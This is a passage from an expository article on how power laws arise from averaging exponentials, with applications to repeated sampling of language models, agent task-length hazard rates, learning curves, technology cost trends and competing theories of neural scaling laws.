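Small errors in the split between parameters and tokens raise the loss only slightly. A model with twice the optimal number of parameters and half the optimal number of tokens has only about 3% more reducible loss. Gopher, with four times Chinchilla's parameters and about a fifth of its tokens, was much further from the optimum. By this fit, an optimal split would have reached Gopher's predicted loss with about half the compute. Developers who always missed the optimum by the same factor would still see the same exponent, because the error would multiply the reducible loss by a constant.

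The optimisation here combines two power laws that the formula already contains, rather than creating one. If the loss instead fell exponentially with both N and D, the best split would make both grow roughly as the square root of compute, and the reducible loss would fall roughly as exp(−c·√C), a stretched exponential.

Optimisation does more in the forest, where it turns a bell curve of sparks into a power-law distribution of fire sizes. It still relies on one power law, between the amount of firebreak and the size of a patch, but that follows from the geometry of dividing up an area. Hoffmann's formula has no such justification. Barkeshli and colleagues say it lacks theoretical support and conflicts with theoretical results for some simple models.

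## Averages and combinations of exponentials

The average of many exponential curves can follow a power law, although no single one does. The curves only need to decay at different rates, with enough of them decaying very slowly, and no growth rule or optimisation is required.

*A Master Equation for Power Laws* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2022) lists combining exponentials as one of three ways to turn another distribution into a power law. Yule's genera are an example, because they grow exponentially and their ages are exponentially distributed. Another way to combine exponentials is to average ones with different rates, which applies to curves as well as distributions.

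### Why the slowest members matter

Suppose each member of a group shrinks as e^(−xk), where k is the time or the number of trials and x is the member's own rate. If the density of rates is proportional to x^(b−1), the total for the group is proportional to

∫ x^(b−1) e^(−xk) dx = Γ(b) · k^(−b)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. Substituting u = xk moves k^(−b) outside the integral and leaves Γ(b), the gamma function, which doesn't depend on k.

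By time k, members with rates well above 1/k have decayed almost to zero, and those with rates well below 1/k have hardly changed. The total is therefore roughly the number of members with rates below 1/k, which is proportional to k^(−b). Once k is large, the distribution of the faster rates has little effect on the total.

If no member has a rate below 0.001, the power law ends around k = 1,000, and the curve falls exponentially after that. Any finite group has a slowest member, so its power law must have a cutoff. If some members have a rate of exactly zero, the curve levels off instead.

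### Repeated attempts by language models

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. On 128 problems from MATH, a standard set of mathematics questions, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters solved 0.27% with one attempt each and 57% with 10,000.

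For these questions, the success rate measures only how often a right answer appears somewhere among the attempts. The rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger model, rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain among methods that pick one final answer was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The team also used 130 problems that require formal proofs in the language Lean, where a proof checker can recognise a correct attempt.

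For most models and tasks, the success rate averaged over problems roughly followed

−ln(average success rate) ≈ c·k^(−b)

where k is the number of attempts. The fit was visibly poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean proofs.

This power law is puzzling because a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt remains unsolved after k attempts with probability (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues showed that the power law comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. When they plotted the seven Pythia models' results on each MATH problem separately, they found the expected exponential fall, which was close to guaranteed because the attempts were independent by design.

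They also proved that, for large k, the curve follows k^(−b) if the density of the success probability p across problems is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it is. The share of problems with a success probability below p is then proportional to p^b for small p. A uniform distribution that starts at zero gives b = 1, but one that starts at any higher value eventually gives an exponential fall because it contains no extremely hard problems.

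### An example with a beta distribution

The beta distribution is a convenient choice for probabilities, and *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had already used it to derive a power law in the number of attempts. Its density is proportional to p^(b−1)(1−p)^(d−1), and averaging (1−p)^k over it gives

average failure rate = Γ(b+d)Γ(d+k) / (Γ(d)Γ(b+d+k))

which approaches a constant times k^(−b) as k grows. With b = 0.5 and d = 1, the average success probability is one third. The table compares this benchmark with two others that have the same average.

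| Attempts per problem | Unsolved if every p is 1/3 | Unsolved if p is uniform from 0.10 to 0.57 | Unsolved if p follows the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 6.1% | 27% |
| 100 | about 1 in 10^17.6 | about 1 in 2 million | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10^176 | about 1 in 10^48 | 2.8% |

In the beta case, a tenth of the problems have a success probability below 1%, and they account for about 85% of the failures that remain after 100 attempts.

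The average failure rate is also the chance that a randomly chosen problem needs more than k attempts. The number of attempts needed therefore has a power-law distribution with a = b, here 0.5. Its mean is infinite, although each problem takes a finite number of attempts on average.

*When More Sampling Hurts (2026)* points out that an exponentially decaying failure rate halves after a fixed number of extra attempts, while one that follows k^(−b) halves only when the number of attempts, k, is multiplied by 2^(1/b). With b = 0.5, each halving quadruples the total number of attempts.

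### What the Pythia exponents mean

The fitted exponent b for the Pythia models rose steadily with size, from 0.194 at 70 million parameters to 0.370 at 12 billion. At those exponents, halving −ln(average success rate) takes about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest.

The proof applies only when k is large enough for most problems to be solved, and the smaller models hadn't reached that point. According to the fitted curves, the smallest model would solve only about 26% of the problems after 10,000 attempts, and the largest about 87%. The explanation is sound, but the exponents measured for the smaller models may differ from those that would appear at large enough k.

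*DecompRL* (2026) interprets the whole curve by measuring a problem's difficulty as ln(1/p) and treating the problem as solved once k reaches 1/p. The fitted formula then requires difficulty to follow a Gumbel distribution, which typically describes the largest of many random values. A problem might have several hidden kinds of difficulty, with the greatest determining how hard it is. This interpretation gives the same power law for very hard problems, where p is near 0, so the curve can't confirm it.

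Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that difficulty may have this distribution because benchmark designers deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and because researchers pay more attention to results that follow a power law. If so, the exponent depends on the choice of problems as well as on the model.

### Forecasting from fewer attempts

The distribution of p determines the success rate for any number of attempts, so Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the distribution first and calculated the curve from it. For problems with no successes in n attempts, they used only the fact that p was probably below about 1/n. On artificial data with a known exponent, their method had about a tenth of the error of fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes, and needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation for the same accuracy. On the real MATH data, the two methods agreed closely when both used every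 attempt.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that this method gave too much weight to very hard problems and so underestimated success at large k. They fitted a beta distribution directly to the number of successes on each problem, and used more of their attempts on the problems that looked hardest. On MATH, their forecasts had the smallest error for nearly every budget and number of attempts. They changed both the fitting and the sampling in this comparison, and couldn't clearly separate the two effects on the real data.

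The straight-line method did worst, sometimes predicting success rates above 100%. One reason is that the early part of a curve can be misleading. Suppose the failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2. A line through the values at 1 and 10 attempts has a slope of −0.89 and predicts a failure rate of 0.2% at 1,000 attempts. The true rate is 1.3%, because the second term, which falls more slowly, makes up most of the failure rate by then.

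*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem determine only the first n moments of the distribution of p (the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ). Whatever the fitting method, any forecast for more than n attempts therefore depends on the form assumed for that distribution. For example, 100 attempts per problem can't distinguish a benchmark in which 5% of problems are impossible from one in which those problems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. After a million attempts per problem, the first benchmark would still have 5% unsolved and the second almost none.

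### The law of practice

Psychologists faced the same problem decades earlier. In *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice* (1981), Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom gathered evidence that the time people take to do a task falls as a power of the number of times they have practised it. The tasks ranged from reading inverted text to making cigars. Under a power law, learning slows down because each further trial removes a smaller share of the remaining excess time. Newell and Rosenbloom explained this by supposing that people learn ever larger patterns, which come up less often.

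With an exponential, each trial removes the same share, so there is no slowdown to explain. Averaging can make one appear. Suppose each learner's excess time falls as e^(−xk), and the rates x follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1 per trial. The average over learners is

1/(1 + 0.1k)

which approaches a power law with an exponent of 1. After 100 trials the group still has 9% of its original excess time, while a learner with the average rate has 0.005%. The group's progress slows because the fast learners have finished and only the slow ones are still improving.

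*The Power Law Repealed* (Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, 2000) compared exponential and power-law fits to 7,910 learning series from 475 people in 24 experiments. The exponential fitted better in every unaveraged data set, and averaging biased the comparison towards the power law. This is strong evidence that the averaged curve misrepresents individual learning, though it doesn't show that individual learning is exactly exponential. One explanation of neural scaling laws relies on a similar average over many skills that a model learns separately.

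### AI agents and the length of a task

AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, succeed less often on longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation group METR, measures a task's length by how long a human takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. This would happen if a task consisted of many steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

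A constant hazard makes the 80% horizon ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, about three times shorter. METR found it to be four to six times shorter. Ord thought the exponential fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve, which has the form

success rate = 1/(1 + (t/h)^q)

where t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. For long tasks, METR's curve falls as the power t^(−q). The two therefore give very different answers far beyond the horizon. With h = 1 hour and q = 1, METR's formula gives a success rate of 1 in 17 on 16-hour tasks, while a constant hazard gives 1 in 65,536.

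*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports a later analysis by Fergus Hamilton that used a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^w). When w is 1, the hazard is constant, and when w is below 1, the curve is a stretched exponential and the hazard falls. Hamilton estimated w at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. A w of 0.75 would make the 50% horizon 4.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, in line with METR's results. Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

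But the curve alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because it averages over tasks. Ord noted in the original paper that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. Averaging over tasks with different constant hazards produces a curve whose hazard appears to fall, because the long tasks that agents complete are mostly the easier ones. Zhao proved that METR's formula with q of 1 or less is always a mixture of constant-hazard curves. When q = 1, the mixture has the same form as in the practice example, with hazards in place of learning rates. In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, Zhao's Weibull fit gave w = 0.53.

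### What repeated runs add

Running an agent twice on the same task can show whether the hazard changes during the task, which the curve alone can't. If a task has a constant hazard x, the chance that two runs both succeed is e^(−xt) · e^(−xt) = e^(−x·2t), the same as for one run at twice the length. This remains true after averaging over tasks, as long as the mix of difficulties doesn't change with length. The matching length is more than double if the hazard falls during a task and less than double if it rises.

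For instance, an agent succeeds on half of the tasks at its 50% horizon. If q = 1 and each task has a constant hazard, two runs on the same task should both succeed a third of the time. The figure would be a quarter if all tasks of that length were equally hard, and a half if the agent always solved half of them and never solved the rest.

Zhao applied this test to METR's records of individual runs. For the leading models, the median matching length was about 1.3 times the original in METR's older data release and 1.4 times in the newer one. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. Zhao also compared only runs from different batches, which reduces the risk that shared technical conditions made runs succeed or fail together. For all five leading models in the older release, the results were still evidence against a constant or falling hazard.

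The newer data are less clear. When Zhao used only tasks with lengths measured by timing people, none of the ten leading models gave a significant result. A matching length below double also doesn't prove that agents become more error-prone as they work, because longer tasks might be harder for agents than you would expect from human working times. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run agents on the same task cut to several lengths. The falling hazard is still unproven, and a constant one remains possible for many models.

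### Two trends in time

Two exponentials can also produce a power law without any averaging. If y falls as e^(−gt) and x grows as e^(rt), then t = ln(x)/r, and substituting gives

y = x^(−g/r)

Devendra Sahal applied this to technology in *A Theory of Progress Functions* (1979). Theodore Wright had proposed in 1936 that the cost of a product falls as a power of the total number made, which people usually attribute to learning from experience. The general form of Moore's law is that cost falls exponentially with time. Sahal pointed out that if total production also grows exponentially, both laws hold at once.

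Suppose cost falls by 10% a year while total production grows by 25% a year. Total production then doubles every 3.1 years, and cost falls by 28% over each doubling. On logarithmic axes, a plot of cost against total production is a straight line with a slope of −0.47, even if production has no effect on cost.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared the laws in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They fitted six formulas to the earlier years of data on each of 62 technologies and checked the forecasts against later years. Wright's law forecast best, but Moore's law was close behind because production had tended to grow exponentially, which made the two laws nearly indistinguishable.

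Wright's law and Moore's law make different predictions when production growth changes. If production in the example took twice as long to double, Wright's law would predict that cost after ten years would be 59% of today's, while Moore's law would still predict 35%. The difference matters when deciding whether to subsidise production to make a technology cheaper, because the subsidy works only if production causes the fall in cost.

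The same problem affects plots of AI capability against training compute for models released over several years. METR found that the 50% time horizon doubled every 207 days, or grew about 3.4-fold a year. If the compute used to train leading models grew fourfold a year over the same period, a plot of horizon against compute would show a power law with an exponent of 0.88. The line would look the same whether compute caused all of the improvement or some of it came from training methods, data or the software around the model, all of which also improved over time.

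Experiments such as those of Hoffmann and colleagues avoid this problem by training models of many sizes with broadly the same methods, so compute varies independently of the date. Their curves show the effect of adding compute to a given method. A plot of released models combines that effect with everything else that changed between releases. Its slope would no longer hold if compute and the other improvements stopped growing at the same relative rates.

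## Neural scaling laws explained by power laws in the data

Controlled training runs show that more parameters and tokens lower the loss, but they don't explain why it falls as a power law. One family of theories attributes the power law to the data. If the things a model can learn decrease steadily in value, and it learns the most valuable first, its progress slows at a rate set by how quickly that value falls. The theories differ on what those things are. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three distinct explanations and describes the causes of scaling laws as poorly understood.

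### The dimension of the data

A picture with a thousand pixels is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. But pictures of one face differ mainly in a few ways, such as angle and lighting, so they lie near a curved surface with few dimensions, called a manifold. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposes that a network maps its inputs onto a manifold with d dimensions and uses its parameters to divide it into small regions.

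Suppose the manifold is a cube with sides of length 1, and the network divides it into N smaller cubes, one per parameter. Each has sides of length s = N^(−1/d). If the network fits a linear function in each small cube, it misses only the curvature, so its error is proportional to s² and its squared error to s⁴. The reducible part of the cross-entropy loss behaves like a squared error when errors are small, so

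reducible loss ∝ s⁴ = N^(−4/d)

and α = 4/d. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(d/4) times the parameters, which is 4 times for d = 8 and 1,024 times for d = 40.

The power law in this derivation comes from the geometry of dividing a space, as with firebreaks in a forest, and doesn't need a power-law distribution. The geometry may also explain why scaling laws hold over such a wide range of sizes, since just halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many parameters.

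Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory by training networks of many sizes to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They measured the dimension d separately, from the activity in each trained network's last hidden layer. For each point, they divided the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. This ratio follows a power-law distribution whose tail exponent is d. Across the teachers, 4/α matched d closely. When a teacher added a function of three inputs to a function of six others, the scaling exponent fit a dimension of six rather than nine, as the theory predicts for a network that learns the two functions separately.

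Small image classifiers also fitted the theory fairly well, but language models did not. In the smallest version of GPT-2, d came out above 90, while Kaplan's α of 0.076 implies 53. Sharma and Kaplan consider this consistent because 4/d is a minimum for α, and simple structure in the data can make the loss fall faster. However, the derivation applies to the reducible loss, and Kaplan's fit left out the loss floor. The refitted α of 0.348 implies a d of only 11.5, a much larger mismatch. Estimates of d are unreliable above about 20, though they usually come out too low. Tokens from a single passage gave a d of about 7, so text may not have a single dimension.

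### Exponents that do not depend on the data

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to the amount of data. With D training examples on the d-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new point to the nearest example is proportional to D^(−1/d), so the data exponent also varies as 1/d. They call this resolution-limited scaling, in which one resource is plentiful and the scarcity of the other limits how finely the network can resolve the manifold.

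Variance-limited scaling occurs when the resource being increased is already plentiful. As a network of fixed size trains on more examples, its loss approaches the best a network of that size can do. The remaining gap comes from chance variation in which examples it saw. The variance of an average over D examples is proportional to 1/D, so the gap also shrinks as 1/D, an exponent of 1, whatever the data. A similar argument gives an exponent of 1 for the width of a very wide network trained on a fixed data set.

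Bahri and colleagues measured exponents close to 1 in both situations, with networks of about 1,000 parameters in one and about 100 training examples in the other. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) stresses that the two kinds of scaling occur together, because one resource always limits performance while another doesn't. Only the exponent of the limiting resource carries information about the data. The exponents fitted to language models are far below 1, which suggests these models are mostly in the resolution-limited regime.

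### Power-law spectra

The calculation is easiest to follow in a linear model, which predicts with a weighted sum of fixed features. The features can be recombined into directions that vary independently, ranked by their variance. These variances are the eigenvalues of the data's covariance matrix, and they often follow a power law. Suppose the i-th is proportional to i^(−(1+α)). A model that has learned the first n directions still lacks all the others, so

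remaining loss ∝ Σ i^(−(1+α)) over i > n ≈ n^(−α)/α

Here n is the number of parameters or the number of examples, whichever is scarce, so the exponent is α for both. With α = 0.35, a tenfold increase in the scarce resource removes 55% of the remaining loss.

The spectrum and the manifold can describe the same thing. Bahri and colleagues use a known theorem that limits how slowly the spectrum of a smooth function on a manifold can fall. In the typical case, the spectrum's α is proportional to 1/d, so higher-dimensional data have a flatter spectrum and a smaller exponent.

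They confirmed that the exponents were equal in linear models with random features, trained on images of handwritten digits. Very wide networks trained in small steps also behave like linear models. But ordinary networks learn their own features, and Bahri and colleagues found that these scaled noticeably better than random ones. The spectrum of the raw data therefore can't determine the exponent by itself.

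### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, replaced directions with skills. They assume that knowledge comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta, such as a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list. A network either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently used ones first. The k-th is useful for a share of tokens

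pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

If every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, the loss remaining after n quanta is the same sum as before and falls as n^(−α). An exact Zipf's law, with a rank exponent of 1, would make α zero, so the frequencies must fall somewhat faster with rank.

If each quantum takes up a fixed number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the parameter exponent is α. Data work differently. If a network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it, the last one it learns satisfies D·pₙ = τ, so

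n ∝ D^(1/(α+1))

reducible loss ∝ D^(−α/(α+1))

With α = 0.35, increasing the number of parameters by a factor of 1,000 increases the number of quanta learned by the same factor and divides the reducible loss by 11. Increasing the number of training tokens by a factor of 1,000 increases the number of quanta by a factor of only 167 and divides the reducible loss by 6. The data exponent should therefore be smaller than the parameter exponent, whereas the spectral theory predicts that they are equal. The table compares both predictions with the fits given earlier.

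| Fit | Parameter exponent, also the spectral theory's data exponent | Data exponent predicted by quanta | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.253 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, Hoffmann's runs | 0.348 | 0.258 | 0.366 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Videau and colleagues, SK-Grid | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

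Michaud and colleagues noted that Hoffmann's exponents were slightly closer to their prediction than to equality, but the refit of the same runs gave exponents closer to equality. The fits favour equal exponents overall, but they vary too much to be conclusive.

The quantisation model works best on data built to match it. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies fell as k^(−1.4). Each task was to report whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. Even here, the exponent for training steps was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. One reason is that rare tasks took fewer steps than expected, but this alone would raise the exponent only to about 0.35. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds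 that the quantisation model usually underestimates this exponent. It proposes a "domino" model in which skills develop one after another, which makes the exponents for steps and parameters equal.

Real language models are harder to fit into this scheme. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of only one. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta. This is possible, but many small steps would look the same as smooth improvement, and they concede that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

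*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* also looks for quanta directly. It groups 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, according to how training on each would change the model's parameters. Many groups reflected a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank to the power −1.24, against an expected −1.08. But the uncertainty in the measured exponent is at least 0.2, and on the artificial tasks the method gave −1.1 when the true value was −1.4. The expected value also comes from a fit without a loss floor. An α of 0.35 would imply −1.35, which is equally compatible with the result.

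### Clusters of related inputs

Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, used percolation theory to try to explain where the frequencies come from. Percolation theory is the study of clusters that form when sites on a grid fill at random. Each site is a possible input, and neighbouring inputs belong to the same cluster if the same function handles both. When few neighbours are connected, the clusters are small and separate. When the share of connected neighbours is above a threshold, one giant cluster spans the grid. At the threshold, cluster sizes follow a power law.

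This joins two of the theories, because each cluster acts as a quantum near the threshold and the giant cluster acts as a single manifold well above it. For high-dimensional data at the threshold, Brill derives exponents of 1 for model size and 0.5 for data. The refit of Hoffmann's runs gives about 0.35 and 0.37. Brill suggests that a model's useful capacity might grow with its width instead of its parameter count. That would lower the predicted exponent for model size to 0.39, but this conversion is a guess.

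The prediction of 1 also depends on a doubtful step. Brill ranks clusters by the share of sites that lie in clusters of at least a given size, which makes size fall as rank to the power −2. But a rank should count clusters rather than sites, and then size falls only as rank to the power −2/3, which is too slow for the quantisation model to produce a power law. Brill's simulations matched the theory, but they generated clusters from randomly chosen sites, so they don't test this step. The model also has no mechanism that keeps data near the threshold. Brill argues that people select data sets that are useful and feasible to learn, and that only data near the threshold are both.

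### From Zipf's law to the loss curve

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derived scaling from older laws about language. Zipf's law, in a version with a rank exponent above 1, implies Heaps' law: the number of distinct items in a text of t tokens grows as t^v, where v is 1 divided by the rank exponent. New items therefore appear at a rate proportional to t^(−(1−v)). If each new item is partly unpredictable, the text's entropy has a component that also grows as t^v, which is Hilberg's hypothesis. A model that has seen D tokens then has a reducible loss of at least

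constant × D^(−(1−v))

Dębowski illustrates this with an artificial text in which every token names one of infinitely many coin flips and gives its result. The first time a flip appears, a model can't predict the result, so its loss on the result is 0.69 nats. After that, the model can use the stored result to predict it. New flips become rarer as the text goes on, so the loss falls.

For this artificial text, the exponents are the same as in the quantisation model, 1 − v for data and (1 − v)/v for parameters. Estimates of v from text compression are about 0.8, which gives exponents of about 0.2 and 0.25. Both are well above Kaplan's exponents and below most of the later fits.

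For more general text, the proof gives only a lower limit on the loss, so 1 − v is the largest possible data exponent. The refitted exponent of 0.37 exceeds 0.2, so either v is at most 0.63 for that training text or the assumptions don't hold. The main assumption is that rare items carry information that common ones don't. This fails for a multiplication table, which has many rare entries that a model can predict once it has learned to multiply.

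### Exponents from measured statistics of text

The theories so far rely on properties of text that are hard to measure, such as its dimension or the frequency of its skills. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead predicted the data exponent from two statistics that researchers can estimate, without fitting any constants to the loss curve.

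One statistic describes how much context helps. The entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards a limit as n^(−γ). The other describes how quickly tokens lose their connection with one another. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β). (This β is not the token exponent in Hoffmann's formula.)

Correlations have to stand out from chance before a model can learn from them. In D tokens of text, the random error in a measured correlation is proportional to 1/√D. A correlation at distance n is detectable if n^(−β) exceeds this error, so the furthest useful distance is

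n* ∝ D^(1/(2β))

If the model makes good use of everything within that distance, its loss is close to the entropy given n* tokens of context, and

reducible loss ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325. Ten times as much text therefore makes the useful context 3.7 times as long and cuts the loss by 35%. The table gives the results for TinyStories and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The fitted exponents come from the first eight points of each loss curve.

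| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (entropy against context) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (correlation against distance) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted data exponent, 95% interval | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

In a more detailed test, Cagnetta and colleagues plotted loss against training tokens separately for each context length n, and the curves were far apart. According to the theory, the curves all have the same shape, with n^(2β) setting the horizontal scale and n^(−γ) the vertical. When the team divided each curve's coordinates by these scales, the curves fell almost exactly on top of one another. For most models, the match got visibly worse when they moved β outside its margin of error.

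The exception was a model styled on Meta's LLaMA language models and trained on TinyStories. Its curves matched best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. A β of 0.65 would imply a data exponent of 0.25, but the model's actual loss curve was still compatible with 0.185. The team does not explain this discrepancy.

The theory also assumes that models learn quickly within the useful context. If they don't, this slower learning sets the exponent. On TinyStories, the losses for contexts of up to 12 tokens approached their floors faster than the overall loss fell, which supports the assumption. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods.

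This is the best quantitative test of any theory in the family, but it covers a narrow range. The useful context reached only a few tens of tokens, while leading models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. The team made data the only limit on performance, so the theory doesn't cover the parameter exponent or the best use of compute. The estimate of γ for WikiText uses only three context lengths. Correlations in WikiText follow a broken power law, and β applies only to distances up to about 32 tokens. If the theory is right, the data exponent should change once there is enough text to reveal longer correlations.

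Another limitation is that the team estimated γ from the total entropy and the data exponent from the total loss, without subtracting a floor from either. The relation between the two still holds, because a floor flattens both curves by the same factor at the matching context length. But with a floor, neither exponent would stay constant at larger scales, and the predictions aren't directly comparable with the refitted exponent of 0.37, which describes the reducible loss.

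### What should happen if the data change

If these theories are right, a scaling exponent is mainly a property of the data. Some evidence supports this. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers and LSTMs, an older design, had similar exponents, and Hestness and colleagues found that better designs didn't steepen their error curves. But the network still matters. Bahri and colleagues found that the exponent rose with a network's width up to a point, and Cagnetta and colleagues report that convolutional networks can learn some artificial hierarchical data more efficiently than transformers. An exponent may therefore depend on both the data set and the broad class of network.

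The training objective also affects which regularities in the text are useful. Almost any regularity can help a model predict the next token, but labelling nouns and verbs requires only a small fraction of them.

Each theory implies that a different change to the data would make the loss fall faster with scale.

| Theory | Change that should raise the exponent |
|---|---|
| Manifold | fewer independent ways for inputs to vary |
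| Spectrum | variance that falls faster from one direction to the next |
| Quantisation | skill frequencies that fall faster with rank |
| Percolation, above the threshold | a giant cluster with fewer dimensions |
| Zipf's law to scaling | fewer new items as the text gets longer |
| Entropy and correlations | context that helps more, or correlations that fade more slowly |

Bahri and colleagues tried two such changes on image classifiers. Merging the 100 categories of a data set into broader ones changed the loss but not the data exponent. Adding random noise to the images strongly affected the exponent. Both results fit the manifold and spectral theories, in which the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels.

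The quantisation model makes a more specific prediction about selecting training text. Suppose α is 0.35, so skill frequencies fall as k^(−1.35), and developers add examples of rare skills until frequencies in the training text fall only as k^(−1.1). If the test text stays the same, the data exponent should rise from 0.26 to 0.32, because rare skills appear sooner in the training text. The parameter exponent should stay at 0.35, because each skill still takes up the same number of parameters.

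Shuffling the sentences of a training corpus would distinguish between two of the other explanations. It would leave the word frequencies unchanged, so a theory based on them alone predicts the same exponent. But it would remove most of the correlation between sentences, so Cagnetta's theory predicts that the loss would almost stop falling once the useful context is as long as a typical sentence.

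## Neural scaling laws explained without power laws in the data

Most of the theories in the previous section need a power law somewhere in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues checked whether one is necessary by training networks on artificial sequences that contain none.

### Random walks on a random graph

The sequences were random walks on an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked. The graph had about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, so the average node had about 13 neighbours, and few nodes had many more. Each step of a walk moved to a neighbour of the current node, chosen with equal probability. Each node was treated as a token, and transformers (the standard design for language models) with two layers learned to predict the next node in walks of 50 nodes.

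The loss approached its floor as a power law, with mean exponents of 1.03 for parameters and 0.75 for data. Exponential fits with a floor had 7 times the squared error for parameters and 24 times for data. The team then tried a Barabási–Albert graph of about the same size, in which the number of links per node does follow a power law. The results were similar, but the power law fitted the parameter curve somewhat worse.

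The power law in data is less surprising, because the task amounts to estimating a table of probabilities. The loss of a learner that counted how often each node follows another would approach the floor as 1/D, as in variance-limited scaling. The transformers' loss fell more slowly, with an exponent of 0.75.

Barkeshli and colleagues also moved step by step from random graphs to real text. They generated sequences from the frequencies of adjacent token pairs in web text, then from small transformers trained on that text. The table gives the mean exponents for two-layer networks and the squared error of the exponential fit divided by that of the power-law fit.

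| Training sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Error ratio, parameters | Error ratio, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks, Erdős–Rényi graph | 1.03 | 0.75 | 7 | 24 |
| Token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 | 56 | 390 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 22 | 60 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 11 | 24 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 15 | 15 |

The parameter exponent falls most between token pairs and the one-layer transformer's text, where the next token starts to depend on more than the previous one. So the data affect the exponents even if a power law in the data isn't needed to produce the scaling law. Training choices affect them too. The parameter exponent for real text was 0.35 instead of 0.50 under a different rule for adjusting initial weights and learning rates to a network's width, although the context length and batch size also differed.

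The experiment doesn't rule out that power laws in text affect language models, since the networks were small and the random-graph results depended on careful tuning. Barkeshli and colleagues also suggest that power laws might develop in a network's internal activity, which they did not measure.

### Width and overlapping features

If the power law doesn't come from the data, it must come from the network or its training. Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and several co-authors have proposed separate mechanisms for a network's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it), its depth (how many layers it has) and its training time.

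The argument about width concerns superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. A language model represents tens of thousands of tokens, and probably even more concepts, as directions in a space with at most a few thousand dimensions. A space of width w has only w mutually perpendicular directions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that the loss depends on how a network handles this shortage of perpendicular directions.

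The model could store the w most frequent features and ignore the rest. The loss is then the total frequency of the ignored features, as in the quantisation model, and it follows a power law only if the frequencies do. The model could instead store every feature and let their directions overlap, so that each feature slightly activates the others.

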